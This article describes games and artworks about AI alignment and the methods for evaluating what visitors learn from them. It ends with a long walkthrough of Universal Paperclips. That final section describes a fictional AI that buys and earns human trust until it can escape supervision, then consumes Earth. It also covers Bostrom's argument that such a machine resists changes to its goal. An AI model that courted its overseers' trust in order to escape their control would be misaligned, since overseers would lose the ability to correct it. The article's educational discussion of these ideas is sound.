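# Games and artworks about AI alignment, and what the public takes from them

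## What AI alignment is and how games and artworks present it

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what people intend and value. Since the late 2010s, game designers, artists and researchers have presented this problem to the public through games and installations, which are artworks that occupy a space visitors enter or act in. They want people to think about where a machine's values come from, who oversees it and what it might do wrong. It is hard to tell whether people do, because the only evidence for many of these works is attendance figures and press reports.

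### The basic terms

A driver asks a navigation app for the quickest way home. The app sends her past a primary school just as lessons end, because that route saves two minutes. She also wanted to avoid driving through a crowd of children, but she never told the app that. The gap between what she asked for and what she wanted is small here, and she can correct for it by taking another road. Alignment researchers worry about the same gap in AI systems that act for longer, with less supervision and more at stake.

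Travel time in this example is a proxy measure, a quantity that stands in for what one cares about but can stop tracking it when someone tries to improve the quantity itself. Many proxies are harmless until then. A call centre may find that its best staff finish the most calls. If it then pays everyone by the call, calls will get shorter, in some cases because the agent hung up. Training an AI system usually means repeatedly adjusting it to score higher on some measure, so a mismatch between the measure and the purpose matters a great deal.

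Value formation is how a system comes to have the goals and preferences it acts on, through design, training or interaction. For example, a family might share one account on a music service. Engineers designed the service to recommend songs people are likely to finish (design), it learned which songs go together from the habits of millions of listeners (training), and it adapted to the family's toddler, who asked for the same nursery rhyme forty times last week (interaction). As a result, the parents now get nursery rhymes at dinner without anyone having chosen that.

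Oversight is people's ability to watch, correct and stop a system. A driving instructor has a simple form of it, since she can see the road, reach the steering wheel and press her own brake pedal. This works because she drives better than the pupil and notices trouble in time. Both conditions may fail with an AI system that acts faster than its supervisor or knows the task better.

Moral risk is the chance of doing serious wrong, either through mistaken values or through mistreating a being whose moral status is uncertain. Teachers who once forced left-handed children to write with the right hand thought they were helping. A cook who drops a live lobster into boiling water doesn't know whether she is causing it pain. Similar wrongs could happen with AI. Engineers could build in bad values that they thought were good, and people could mistreat a system that turned out to have interests.

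### Arguing with rules

A museum can explain these ideas in wall text, but a game can also make an argument through its rules. Ian Bogost (2008), in *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, calls this procedural rhetoric: argument through rules rather than words or pictures. In his account, rules define a space of possible moves, and players learn what a game means by trying them. Hide-and-seek works this way too. When children make an older player count for longer so that the little ones can hide better, the rule expresses an idea of fairness that nobody has to state.

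Bogost's gentlest example is Animal Crossing, a Nintendo game about life in a village of animals. The player owes a mortgage to the local shopkeeper, Tom Nook. The player fills the house with furniture, takes out a bigger loan for a bigger house, and then wants more furniture for the new rooms. After each large repayment, Nook expands his shop, which grows from a wooden shack into a two-storey department store. No character lectures the player about debt, but Bogost's five-year-old son began to see the dilemma because he wanted both the furniture and the house.

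The McDonald's Videogame, by the Italian art collective Molleindustria, has a much angrier tone. The player runs the pasture, slaughterhouse, restaurant and head office. Land is short, and getting more means bribing a governor, bulldozing rainforest or clearing away a settlement. Growth hormones fatten the cattle faster but bring complaints from health critics, whom the head office can quieten with lobbying. A player who removes diseased cows has less meat to sell. Trying to keep the company afloat leads the player into corruption. Bogost reports that staying in business requires a player to use the hormones, pressure foreign governments and pay for public relations.

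A game can have players act out a thesis that they might read in a wall text, agree with and forget. *Introduction to the Issue*, a journal editorial, notes that an article can describe how beef gets from the field to a child's meal, while a game on the same subject has the player slaughter the cow and serve the tainted meat for profit. The player then has her own motive for what she does. This is particularly useful for presenting alignment. To show that a capable system with a badly chosen target will neglect everything else, a game can give the player such a target, reward her for hitting it, and leave her to notice what she has stopped looking at.

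None of this makes the argument true. Molleindustria decided that clean farming would be unprofitable, and the player experiences that decision as a discovery. A designer who disagreed could have made it profitable. The US Army used the same technique in America's Army, a free shooting game it released in 2002 for recruitment. A player who turns a weapon on the drill sergeant is immediately put in a prison cell. Bogost considers this an effective argument for the chain of command, and he warns that players may want to question such values before absorbing them. In 2004 he designed a game for Illinois Republicans that presented their positions on issues such as medical malpractice law.

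His theory also leaves open whether games persuade their players. Bogost notes that modern rhetoric counts an argument as successful when it expresses an idea well, whether or not it influences anyone. His evidence is close readings of games, and the only player he describes at any length is his own son.

### What the visitor does

Works about alignment differ most in the role they give the visitor, and some have her act as the machine. In Universal Paperclips, which has hardly any pictures, the player is an AI whose single goal is to make paperclips. In 2025, visitors to Frost Science, a museum in Miami, could also play an AI in *2065*, an open-world video game by the artist Lawrence Lek, according to the museum's announcement of the show, *Explore the Past, Present, and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This design suits procedural rhetoric because the player feels the pull of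 the goal herself. But she may also get bored, feel guilty, or refuse an order just to see what happens, and a real system might not do any of that. Playing an AI raises the question of alignment only if the rules set the machine's goal against something people care about.

In other works the visitor is the machine's maker or judge. She picks the examples it learns from, sets its rules, or decides which of its actions was right. This puts responsibility on people, who are responsible for real systems too, and it can reveal disagreements between visitors. But the designer sets the options, so a visitor who must choose between two can't reply that both are bad, or that no machine should be making the choice.

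An artwork can also let people watch a real machine, as in Cat Royale, in which a robot played with cats under human supervision. At Science Gallery London's exhibition *AI: Who's Looking After Me?*, which ran until January 2024, visitors considered the idea of a robot cat sitter and then decided whether they would trust a robot with their own pet, The Conversation reports. Watching a real machine has an advantage over playing a scripted game, because the machine may fail in ways its makers did not plan. But visitors see one machine briefly, under conditions its keepers chose, and if it works well while they watch, they can't infer much about how it might fail.

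The designs overlap in practice. Guests meet Sony's robot puppy aibo, also on show in Miami, and have a small part in making it, because playing with it helps shape its personality.

### What such works set out to do, and what counts as success

Artists brought other contested technologies to the public before AI, but researchers have learned less from that than one might hope. The literature review *Art for public engagement on emerging and controversial technologies* (2022), by Fraaije and colleagues, covers 30 studies from 2000 to 2018 on the effect of art in organised public engagement. In these studies, art helped mainly by reaching wider audiences, prompting individuals to reflect, and showing how technologies come into being and interact with the world, which is roughly what the organisers of such projects usually want.

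Thirty studies in nineteen years is few for all emerging and controversial technologies together. Fraaije and colleagues conclude that little is reliably known about what works in art-based engagement and why. They call for empirical research on outcomes, especially on whether art leads to reflection and change in groups and not only in individuals. They also warn against instrumentalisation, which means treating art as a mere tool for someone else's purpose. Their review stops in 2018, before most of the games and installations about alignment appeared, so it can't show whether those do any better.

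Judging whether a game or artwork about alignment "worked" is difficult partly because the word can mean several things. Reach is how many people encountered the work, and enjoyment is whether they liked it. Understanding is whether they can now explain or predict something they couldn't before, such as why a system with a sensible-looking target might do damage. A changed attitude is a shift in what they want, fear or trust. People easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another, and they usually start from reach because ticket desks and server logs record it automatically.

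These outcomes can occur independently of one another. A visitor may love a robot and misunderstand it completely, or grasp exactly how a system can go wrong and keep the opinion of AI she came in with. She may also leave much more frightened without having understood anything, and a survey that asks only about attitudes would record that as an effect. Bogost reports that over a million people registered for America's Army in its first six months and that more than 600,000 of them finished the basic training, but those figures don't show whether the players thought differently about the army afterwards. The players who finished also differ from those who gave up. This distortion, known as self-selection, also occurs whenever only the keenest visitors fill in a questionnaire. To measure understanding or attitude, researchers have to ask people, preferably with the same questions before and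 after a visit.

### Two exhibitions about how AI works

Many people encounter AI in museum exhibitions that have little to do with alignment. A large touring exhibition and a new national museum, for example, both focus heavily on history and technology, though two examples can't show what most AI exhibits are like.

The touring exhibition is *AI: More than Human*, which the Barbican Centre in London opened in May 2019. It has since travelled to the Netherlands, China, Spain and Canada, among other places, and reached the Frost Museum of Science in Miami in May 2025. Barbican Immersive's *AI more than human* (2024), a presentation for potential host venues, describes the exhibition's four parts. The first covers old dreams of artificial life, such as the golem of Jewish legend, and the second covers the development of computing and neural networks. The third, "Data Worlds", covers ethical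 questions about whether technology will amplify human prejudice, who will be responsible for mistakes, and what will happen to privacy, freedom and truth. The fourth covers artificial life and biology.

Some of that borders on alignment. Gender Shades, a project by the researcher Joy Buolamwini, exposes bias in facial recognition software, and such bias is one way a system can fail to do what people value. Accountability is close to oversight. Frost Science also promised visitors the question of whether machines will ever outsmart us, but that question is about ability, while alignment concerns what such a machine would try to do. Even aibo, a robot dog that illustrates value formation, appears in the section on the history of AI as an example of a robot that learns. The curators had advice that could have taken them further, since one of their advisers, Anders Sandberg, worked at Oxford's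 Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers wrote some of the early literature on risks from advanced AI. The exhibition's age may partly explain why it doesn't go further. Every work that the Miami museum names in its announcement was already in the previous year's tour presentation, and the exhibition itself dates from 2019, well before chatbots made AI an everyday matter.

The organisers report the exhibition's success in visitor numbers. The design studio Universal Everything, which made one of the exhibits, gives a figure of over 88,000 for the London run. TEO Exhibitions' *AI: More than Human*, a listing for museums that want to hire the show, reports more than 114,000 for Barcelona, the second-highest attendance in that venue's three decades. For Miami, Loughborough University reports over 10,000 visitors in the first week and more than 50,000 by the end of June 2025. Every museum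 ticket there included the exhibition, so that count may include many people who came for the aquarium. Barbican Immersive's presentation lists exact attendance for its earlier shows, such as 616,801 for *Digital Revolution*, but has no figures on what visitors learned.

The newer Museum of Singularity in Astana belongs to Alem.ai, an AI centre. Tengrinews' *President Tokayev announces the launch of Alem.ai* (2025) reports that Kazakhstan's president announced the centre's launch at a technology forum in 2025. The museum is named after the technological singularity, a supposed moment when technology develops so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Astana Hub describes an interactive space on the principles behind AI and its history, from seventeenth-century philosophy to today's generative models. Despite the museum's name, this description does not dwell on whether people would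 still be in control. GOV.KZ's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026), an official notice, gives a similar account.

Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *В Музее сингулярности сложные технологии объясняют через игру* (roughly, "The Museum of Singularity explains complex technologies through play") describes a reporter's visit in more detail. Visitors talk to ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, see a word turn into a point among other words, play chess against a robot arm and try to tell pictures made by people from those made by AI. The reporter beat the algorithm three to two at this last task. In the AI Cinema, visitors choose a hero, a genre and a conflict, and a model makes the trailer. The reporter picked a battle against rebellious machines and a new empire under AI rule, and half a minute later watched an octopus-like cyborg fighting robot soldiers. This is the only mention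 of machines turning on people in the reporter's account.

One exhibit comes close to showing how an AI's values form. Visitors act as the AI's teacher and sort pictures by hand into categories such as animals, architecture or transport, while a guide explains that AI can't learn this by itself and that people have to give it examples. That is true of some kinds of training, but language models learn mostly from text that nobody has sorted. The exhibit correctly shows that what a machine treats as the right answer can come from whoever did the sorting. But hardly anyone disputes which pictures show animals, and no one is affected if the machine gets one wrong. The exhibit would be about alignment if visitors sorted requests into those a machine should obey and those it should refuse, and then saw how the next visitor sorted them.

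## How researchers study what visitors understood

A visitor who sorts pictures for the machine in Astana may learn that its answers come from people like her, or she may only enjoy the sorting. Researchers have to study visitors to find out, which museums were doing long before they had AI exhibits. Most of the museums' methods also suit games and artworks. The quicker methods record what people did, while finding out what they understood takes longer and usually involves far fewer people.

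### Counts, time and logs

The time visitors spend at an exhibit is a bit more informative than a ticket count, because they can't learn from an exhibit they walked past. To measure it, an observer follows one visitor at a time with a stopwatch and a plan of the gallery. Harknett (2025), in *Visitor Observation*, a guide for Cambridge's university museums, counts a stop only when the visitor stands still and looks. The observer records how many seconds the stop lasts and whether the visitor takes a photograph or talks about the object. She then picks the next person by a fixed rule, such as the third through the door, because she might otherwise favour people who look interested.

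Serrell (2010), in *Paying More Attention to Paying Attention*, compared such studies from 50 exhibitions and calculated two figures for each. The first, the sweep rate, is the floor area divided by the average length of a visit, so a high rate means people rushed. The second is the share of visitors who stopped at more than half of the exhibits. In the Smithsonian's Hall of Mammals, visitors spent an average of 13 minutes in 25,000 square feet, or about 1,900 square feet a minute, compared with an average of 300 for the sample. Serrell puts the typical visit to an exhibition at 20 minutes.

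She describes attention as a prerequisite for learning and cites research in which people who stayed longer learned more. But time is a proxy measure too. At Moneyville, one of the exhibitions in her sample, visitors stayed longer partly because they were queueing. At Furniture City, in Grand Rapids, some visitors ran through the exhibition, yet exit questionnaires suggested that people had understood the main ideas.

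Visitors can also stay at an exhibit without learning much from it. For *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues interviewed staff of Chinese science museums every year from 2023 to 2026. One employee described a beautiful installation that children controlled with gestures. The children stayed, but when the museum checked, they remembered less about the artefact than people who had read an ordinary label. Meng and colleagues never saw the museum's figures, so this is one employee's account. More generally, Harknett cautions that a visitor who spends five minutes in front of a text panel may be either absorbed or confused.

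Games can log more than an observer could write down. Play logs, such as those from Project Basilisk, a game about running an AI laboratory, can show what players chose and where they gave up, without players having to agree to an interview. But the logs don't record players' reasons. A player who switches off the safety tests may think they are useless, or may just want to see the disaster.

Researchers can learn more from the questions visitors ask. *How to Make Museums More Interactive?* (2025) describes a chatbot that received 727 questions during a month-long exhibition. About 600 were simple factual questions, and 24 were hypothetical ("what would happen if"). Visitors often strayed from the subject. For a work about alignment, researchers would do well to read the hypothetical questions first, because a visitor who asks what a machine would do if nobody stopped it already has some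 idea of the machine and is testing it. Researchers still can't tell from the log what the visitor made of the answer.

### Watching people play

An observer who takes notes on visitors' behaviour, as well as timing it, can see whether they use a work the way its makers intended. We Dare You, an installation at the Danish Architecture Center in Copenhagen, has nothing to do with AI but shows how this works. Visitors put on a virtual-reality headset and walk along a real metal plank, two centimetres above the floor. In the headset, the window in front of them shatters and the plank sticks out of the building, three floors up. At the end they can jump. The centre hoped that people would use the installation to see its architecture from an angle they could never otherwise have, but they did not use it that way.

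For *We Dare You* (2020), Ioannidis, Eklund and Løvlie followed the installation from before it opened until after the first pandemic closure. Ioannidis, who worked at the centre as a researcher, watched about 150 visitors over three days. The team also interviewed five people responsible for the project and two floor staff, and reviewed 276 questionnaires that floor staff had filled in after their shifts.

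Visitors loved the exhibit. Children hung from the handrail or ran along the plank, and a few hit the real window. Families filmed each other, and people sat on the nearby stairs to watch strangers hesitate at the two-centimetre drop. Staff had mixed feelings. One floor host doubted that visitors got much out of it architecturally and called it mostly "a fun experience". A project manager wished something before the jump had helped people understand the building. Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that once the centre invited people to play, it could no longer control how they behaved.

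This is good evidence that visitors did things the makers hadn't planned, but weak evidence about learning, because nobody tested afterwards what visitors knew about the building. The doubts come from staff, who hear visitors scream on the plank but don't hear what they tell friends later. The same uncertainty would arise with a game about alignment if players chose to end the world because that ending had the best animation. An observer would see them laughing and couldn't tell whether they had understood the warning.

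### Recording conversations

Visitors who come in groups explain things to each other, and researchers can record these conversations. The US National Research Council's *Surrounded by Science* (2010) describes how Sue Allen, a researcher at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, analysed the talk of pairs of visitors at an exhibition about frogs. She sorted their remarks into five categories: noticing things, interpreting them, connecting them with something else, working out how to use an exhibit, and expressing feelings. Noticing came up at 70% of the types of exhibit and interpreting at 56%. A tank that looked empty prompted some of the best reasoning, as when two visitors wondered whether the toads had buried themselves or were camouflaged. Timing their long stop at the tank would not have revealed this reasoning.

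Researchers working with the same museum later did this for an AI exhibition, Adventures in AI, which had more than 30 interactive exhibits on subjects such as neural networks and bias in data. Over seven weeks, 17 groups (52 people) wore microphones during visits of 20 to 80 minutes, producing more than 20 hours of audio. The researchers picked out moments when visitors engaged with the content and distinguished seven kinds of behaviour: questioning, consuming, creating, explaining, connecting, predicting and evaluating. They also spent three days in the exhibition observing and informally interviewing 28 groups.

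The researchers then classed each behaviour as "hanging out", "messing around" or "geeking out", labels from earlier research on informal learning. At one exhibit, an AI places visitors' photographs along a spectrum. Friends who took pictures and laughed were hanging out. Those who tried several pictures to see where each would land were messing around, and those who tested a theory about what the AI was detecting were geeking out.

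Of the seven categories, explaining and predicting are the closest to understanding. But the categories describe what kind of thinking a visitor did and don't show whether she was right. She can confidently predict the wrong thing. The results are also preliminary. The recordings missed gestures and silent concentration, and people who know they are wearing a microphone may try to sound clever.

Who said something first also matters. Greenwald, Cavero and colleagues, in *Building Blocks for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, followed seven family groups through an AI exhibit and then walked back through it with them, asking about what they had done. A five-year-old explained that the machine had misjudged her expression because her mouth was silly and her eyes weren't. From the interview alone, the researchers would have credited her with the whole explanation, but observers had heard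 her mother suggest it to her earlier. The researchers still credit the girl with understanding that the machine looks at different parts of her face.

### Interviews and meaning maps

Interviewers usually look for recurring themes in their transcripts, a method called thematic analysis. Meng and colleagues read all their interviews several times, labelled them line by line, grouped the labels into possible themes, and went back to the transcripts to split or merge the themes. If visitors to a work about alignment said "it just did what they told it" and "nobody said when to stop", researchers might group both remarks under a theme such as "the machine takes orders literally".

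Themes show the range of ideas people have, but they are a poor guide to how common each idea is. An idea that comes up in eight of twenty interviews isn't necessarily held by 40% of visitors. Themes also depend on the analyst, so in some projects two people label the transcripts separately and compare results. Meng and colleagues used a version of the method that omits this check, and instead kept notes on their own leanings. They suspected, for example, that a background in AI research might tempt them to treat opposition to AI as ignorance.

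People also want to please the interviewer. Meng and colleagues warn that museum staff may have shaped their answers for a team of technology researchers. A visitor who has just played with an artist's robot is unlikely to tell the artist that she was bored. It helps if someone who didn't make the work interviews her and asks her to explain it instead of rating it.

For the same reason, visitors' agreement that a work "made me think" means little. Agreeing is easy, and a person can think hard and still reach a false conclusion. A student quoted by the National Research Council said that A Question of Truth, an exhibition in Ontario about science and society, "makes us think a lot about our beliefs", and was surprised that "the gene that affects the color of your skin was so small and unimportant". The reflection sounds sincere, but many genes affect skin colour, not one. To test understanding,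 a researcher could describe a new case, such as a hospital that rewards its booking system for short waiting lists, and ask what might go wrong. A visitor who replies that the system might make it harder to get on the list has understood something about proxy measures.

In personal meaning mapping, each visitor gets a sheet of paper with a word or picture in the middle and writes or draws whatever it brings to mind, once before the visit and again afterwards. An evaluator can then count the ideas, group them by subject and judge how fully the visitor developed each one. Someone who wrote "metal" and "factory" around the word "robot" before the visit might add "who decides what it wants?" afterwards. The University of Cambridge Museums tracked visitors and gave them questionnaires for years, then turned to these maps to understand in more depth what people took away. Okochi, Littrell and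 colleagues, in *Water Meaning Maps in We are Water Exhibit Evaluation*, adapted the maps for rural and Tribal libraries in the American Southwest, where visitors mapped what water meant in their own communities.

Harknett (2025) points out in *Meaning Maps* that the method needs some literacy and can produce a great deal of material to analyse. A fuller second map is also ambiguous, because the visitor may have learned something, or she may have had more time and known what to do with the paper.

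### Asking the same question before and after

A pre/post study measures change more directly. The numbers in this example are invented. An exhibition has 1,000 visitors, and 40 of them answer a question about AI on the way in and again on the way out. The first time 24 get it right, and the second time 30 do. The share of correct answers has gone from 60% to 75%, and the museum may be tempted to announce a 15-point rise in understanding. But the totals hide what happened to individuals:

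| | Right after the visit | Wrong after the visit |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the visit** | 21 | 3 |
| **Wrong before the visit** | 9 | 7 |

Nothing changed for 28 people. Of the other 12, 9 improved and 3 got worse. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired answers like these, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the visit made no difference. In that case, each of the 12 was as likely to improve as to get worse, like the toss of a fair coin. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 598 have at least nine heads or at least nine tails, which gives a probability (p) of about 0.15.

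Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they treat a result as more than chance, so this rise could well be luck. If the split had been ten to two, p would have been about 0.04, so a single visitor can decide whether the exhibition seems to work. The result doesn't show that the exhibition taught nothing, either, because forty people are too few to tell. The three who got worse may have guessed right at the entrance, in which case some of the nine who improved probably guessed right at the exit.

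More answers would reduce the role of luck but not self-selection. The 40 are the 4% of visitors who were willing to fill in a form twice. The visitors are also a selected group. Eccles, Herman and colleagues recruited participants through two London exhibits about algorithms. In *Introducing the Method of Exhibit-Based Research*, they note that people who go to exhibits typically come from a limited area and a limited range of backgrounds. Serrell adds that visitors who have bought a ticket usually stay longer, to get their money's worth. A researcher can approach every tenth visitor and record who refuses, but this still leaves out people who never came.

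Answering the first questionnaire can also change how a visitor answers the second. Having seen the questions, she may look for the answers during her visit and so do better at the exit. If a question is about her attitude, she may also have worked out which answer the museum wants. Researchers can check for this by questioning some visitors only at the exit. If those visitors do worse than the ones who had already seen the questions, part of the apparent learning came from the questionnaire.

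### Comparison groups and later follow-up

A before-and-after study can't show what would have happened without the visit. In a randomised comparison, researchers assign volunteers to two groups by chance. One group might play a game about alignment while the other reads an article on it, and then everyone answers the same questions. Keen people are split roughly equally between the groups, and the questions affect both groups alike. If the players do better by more than chance would explain, the game taught more than the article did. The result still applies only to the kind of people who volunteer, and if bored players leave halfway through, the groups are no longer comparable.

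A study's comparison group determines what it can show. The National Research Council describes an experiment by Robert Reiser and colleagues in which 23 children aged three and four watched Sesame Street. Adults asked one group to name the letters and numbers on the screen, while the other group watched without being asked. Three days later, the children in the first group were better at naming them. Since both groups had seen the programme, the experiment tested the effect of the adults' questions, not of the programme itself. The Council does not mention random assignment, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

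Waiting three days made that result more convincing, because people can repeat something at the exit and forget it within days. By the time of a delayed follow-up, though, some people have dropped out and the rest have been reading the news. Meng and colleagues ran into both problems. They started with 23 museum employees in 2023 and had 19 left in 2026. One of those who left had been among the strongest opponents of AI, so the group may have looked friendlier to AI partly because he was gone. AI also became ordinary everywhere during those three years, and the researchers could not separate the effects of this from the effects of what had happened in the museums. They also suspected that the yearly interviews had made people pay more attention to AI.

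### Whether art should be tested for learning

An artist may object that her work has no correct answer, so a test with correct answers measures something she never attempted. In *Staying open to interpretation*, Sengers and Gaver (2006) similarly argue that designers of interactive technology need not aim for a single clear meaning, and that competing interpretations can usefully coexist. Eric Dimond, who directs exhibitions at the Exploratorium, likewise says in Axios' *Museum exhibit on AI prompts hard questions* (2025) that his team wants to raise questions without dictating which ones. King (2011) summarises Pekarik's related complaint that evaluators who look for intended outcomes record only effects that fit categories they chose in advance.

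A fixed test before and after the visit is the method most vulnerable to this objection. Open interviews and meaning maps avoid it fairly well, since visitors choose what to bring up. Recorded conversation does too, provided that researchers don't discard everything unrelated to the museum's goals. Gaver (2006), in *Cultural Commentators for Polyphonic Assessment*, goes further and has several outside commentators interpret a design, each from their own point of view. This can produce a much richer account than a test score, although commentators such as journalists and filmmakers are even less typical of the public than people who fill in questionnaires. Ioannidis and colleagues want museums to treat unplanned play as part of the design and keep adapting the work to it.

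Funders may still want a study of what visitors understood. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a chapter on playing critically with language models, calls open play with these models risky for museums because museums depend on public authorities and wealthy donors. Academics who make critical works also face pressure from their field. In *Double Binds and Double Blinds*, Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers describe how they engage tactically with their field's usual practices to be part of it. A study that accompanies an artwork may therefore exist partly to get the work published.

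The artists are right that a test can't settle what a work means. Visitors can reasonably disagree about whether a robot is sinister or touching, but whether it learned from watching them or followed a script is a matter of fact. An artist who tells the public that her work explains how machines acquire values has made a claim that others can check. How much checking is reasonable depends on the claim. In *Planning your evaluation*, Harknett recommends methods in proportion to the project and wants galleries to remain places that people enjoy. Twenty good conversations at the exit may be enough for a small installation, but a game's makers need a comparison group if they say that it changes how thousands of people think about AI.

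## Universal Paperclips: playing a machine with one goal

Universal Paperclips is a free browser game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. The player starts by selling them to customers and ends by turning everything in the universe into paperclips. Frank Lantz, who then directed the Game Center at New York University, released the game in October 2017. He had expected to spend a weekend on it while teaching himself the programming language JavaScript, but it took him nine months, according to Wired. The game consists almost entirely of text, numbers and buttons, so most of what a player can learn about alignment comes from its rules.

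### The thought experiment behind the game

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. A well-meaning team of programmers might create the paperclip maker by making a big mistake when designing its goals. It would then turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

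Becoming more intelligent wouldn't lead the machine to abandon its goal of making paperclips. Bostrom argues that an agent with one clear top goal judges every option by that goal, including the option of changing it. A different goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to resist the change. Bostrom finds the same argument reassuring for a friendly machine, which would have no reason to give up its friendliness.

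Paperclips are a deliberately dull example. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts a grander one from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine given the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. Both stories rely on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal.

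Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the paperclip idea probably began on a mailing list. In his version, the makers lose control of the goal as the machine improves, and its goal becomes making tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. According to *paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, many people instead took the story to be about a machine that someone had told to make paperclips. Lantz's game is closer to this popular version, in which people ask for the wrong thing.

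### Selling clips and earning trust

Lantz made Universal Paperclips an incremental or "clicker" game, a genre that many designers look down on. In these games, the player collects something, spends it on ways to collect it faster, and waits a lot. Ian Bogost had parodied the genre in Cow Clicker, where the player can click on a cow once every six hours. When Lantz told him how to make Cow Clicker more fun, Bogost replied that Lantz had missed the point.

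Universal Paperclips opens with a counter at zero and a button. Each click turns an inch of wire into a paperclip, which goes on sale for 25 cents. The player sets the price, buys wire, pays for marketing and soon buys AutoClippers, which make clips automatically. At this stage the machine's goal does no harm, because the machine needs money for wire and can only get it by making clips that people want to buy.

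At 2,000 clips a message announces "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification". The machine now has two units of trust, one already invested in a processor and one in memory. Processors produce operations, which pay for research projects, and each unit of memory lets the machine store 1,000 of them. Human trust therefore limits how capable the machine can become. It earns more by making more clips, and the Universal Paperclips Wiki, which players maintain, lists the thresholds. Each one is the sum of the previous two:

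| Clips made in total | Trust earned from clips |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 4 |
| 8,000 | 5 |
| 13,000 | 6 |
| 89,000 | 10 |
| 987,000 | 15 |
| about 11 million | 20 |
| about 121 million | 25 |

The player needs 100 units of trust to get past the first stage. Pleasing people earns trust much more quickly than making clips, because every five more units take about eleven times as many clips. A player who relied on clips alone would have to make about 570 sextillion (a sextillion is a one followed by 21 zeros).

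Research projects earn the player 66 units of trust in total. Writing a limerick earns one. So does a project named after Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. That project also unlocks four others that earn far more: a cure for cancer (10), world peace (12), an end to global warming (15) and a cure for male baldness (20).

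After that the machine can buy trust. Suppose a player has made 101 million clips and finished all the other trust projects. She has earned 24 units from clips and 66 from projects, and spent one on Hypno Harmonics, which influences customers with sound, so she has 89. The first "token of goodwill" to her supervisors costs $500,000 and earns one unit, the second costs $1 million, and the price then doubles each time. The eleven gifts she still needs cost $1,023.5 million. If she waits until she has made 121 million clips, she earns another unit and doesn't need the last gift, which costs $512 million.

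Trust is the game's version of oversight. The supervisors hold the machine back until it has proved useful, and they treat its good deeds as evidence of good intentions. Under Lantz's rules, nobody ever examines its goal. A machine whose only goal is making paperclips would also cure cancer if that got it more processors, and this one has learned what its supervisors reward.

### Releasing the HypnoDrones

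The machine escapes by releasing the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". Designing them takes 70,000 operations, so the machine needs 70 units of memory, and releasing them takes 100 trust. A player who has put too much trust into processors and too little into memory gets stuck. This happened to Wired's reporter, who clicked for hours until Lantz advised him to open the browser's programming console and give himself more memory.

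When the drones go out, the player sees messages that the machine has full autonomy and that all of Earth's resources are available for making clips. The supervisors granted trust one unit at a time, and no single grant looked like handing over the planet. They cannot take that trust back. In 2003, Bostrom warned that even a machine confined to an isolated computer and able to communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to let it out.

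The change is visible in the game's code. 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, a history of the game, reprints the few lines that add a processor. These lines check that the player has either trust or a "swarm gift", something the machine later receives from its own drones. Once a variable called humanFlag is at zero, each new processor uses up a gift, so upgrades are still limited, but the machine no longer needs anything from people.

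### Consuming the Earth

Money, customers and public demand now disappear from the screen. The player builds solar farms, drones that gather matter, drones that turn it into wire, and factories. A counter shows how much matter is left, starting at about six octillion grams, roughly the real mass of the Earth. To leave the planet, she has to use all the matter and have five octillion clips, 120,000 operations and a large store of power.

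The game never shows what happens to people. Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, points out that the display contains only what matters for making paperclips, and people no longer matter for that. The machine doesn't hate anyone, and the design cleverly gives the player no reason to either. One player wrote that it was "amazing how easily" the game had moved them from selling people clips to turning those people into clips.

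The player spends most of the first stage on money, trust and memory, which she would need just as much if she were making staples instead of paperclips. A review in Vice connects this with the "basic drives" that the scientist Steve Omohundro proposed, such as self-preservation, self-improvement and gathering resources. These drives would help with almost any goal, so a machine might develop them whatever its makers had asked for.

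### Probes and value drift

In the third stage the machine sends probes into space, where they copy themselves. The player gives them trust of their own and divides it between abilities such as speed, exploration, self-replication and defence against hazards. More trust makes the probes more effective, but some of them stop sharing the goal, which the game calls value drift. 50 Years of Text Games reproduces one display in which the probes have had 77.6 octillion descendants and 5.9 octillion of these, about one in thirteen, have drifted. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, the player can start to arm her probes against these "Drifters" when there are a million of them.

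The machine now has its own alignment problem. The reviewer in Vice calls this a neat inversion, because the player must trust her probes just as her supervisors once trusted her. It also complicates Bostrom's argument that an agent wouldn't deliberately change its own top goal, since an agent that wants its copies to share the goal may still fail to build them that way.

The player learns little about value formation from this stage, though. The rules don't explain why a probe drifts. The player can't examine a Drifter, correct it or find out what it wants, only shoot it. One player stopped all production to see whether the Drifters would leave the fleet alone, but they kept attacking. The war even helps the machine, because victories earn honour, which the player can use to raise the limit on her probes' trust.

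### The ending

The share of the universe explored stays at 0.000000000000% for hours. Then it starts to rise, and one player reported that the last half took a few seconds at most. Lantz told GamesBeat, in *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, that people have little intuitive grasp of exponential growth and that a good clicker game lets them feel it. Growth is much bumpier in the earlier stages, with shortages and long waits, and the Vice reviewer thought this was hardly the runaway growth predicted by people who expect a technological singularity.

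When no matter is left, the Emperor of Drift sends a message, which appears in the list of upgrades. The Drifters have lost, but the machine has nothing left to do, and they offer it exile in a new universe. If the player accepts, she starts again with a small bonus. If she refuses, the Drifters vanish for good and the only material left is the machine itself. She takes apart the probes, the drones, the factories, the processors and finally the memory, and makes the last clips by clicking the button from the first screen. The total is 30 septendecillion clips, a three followed by 55 zeros.

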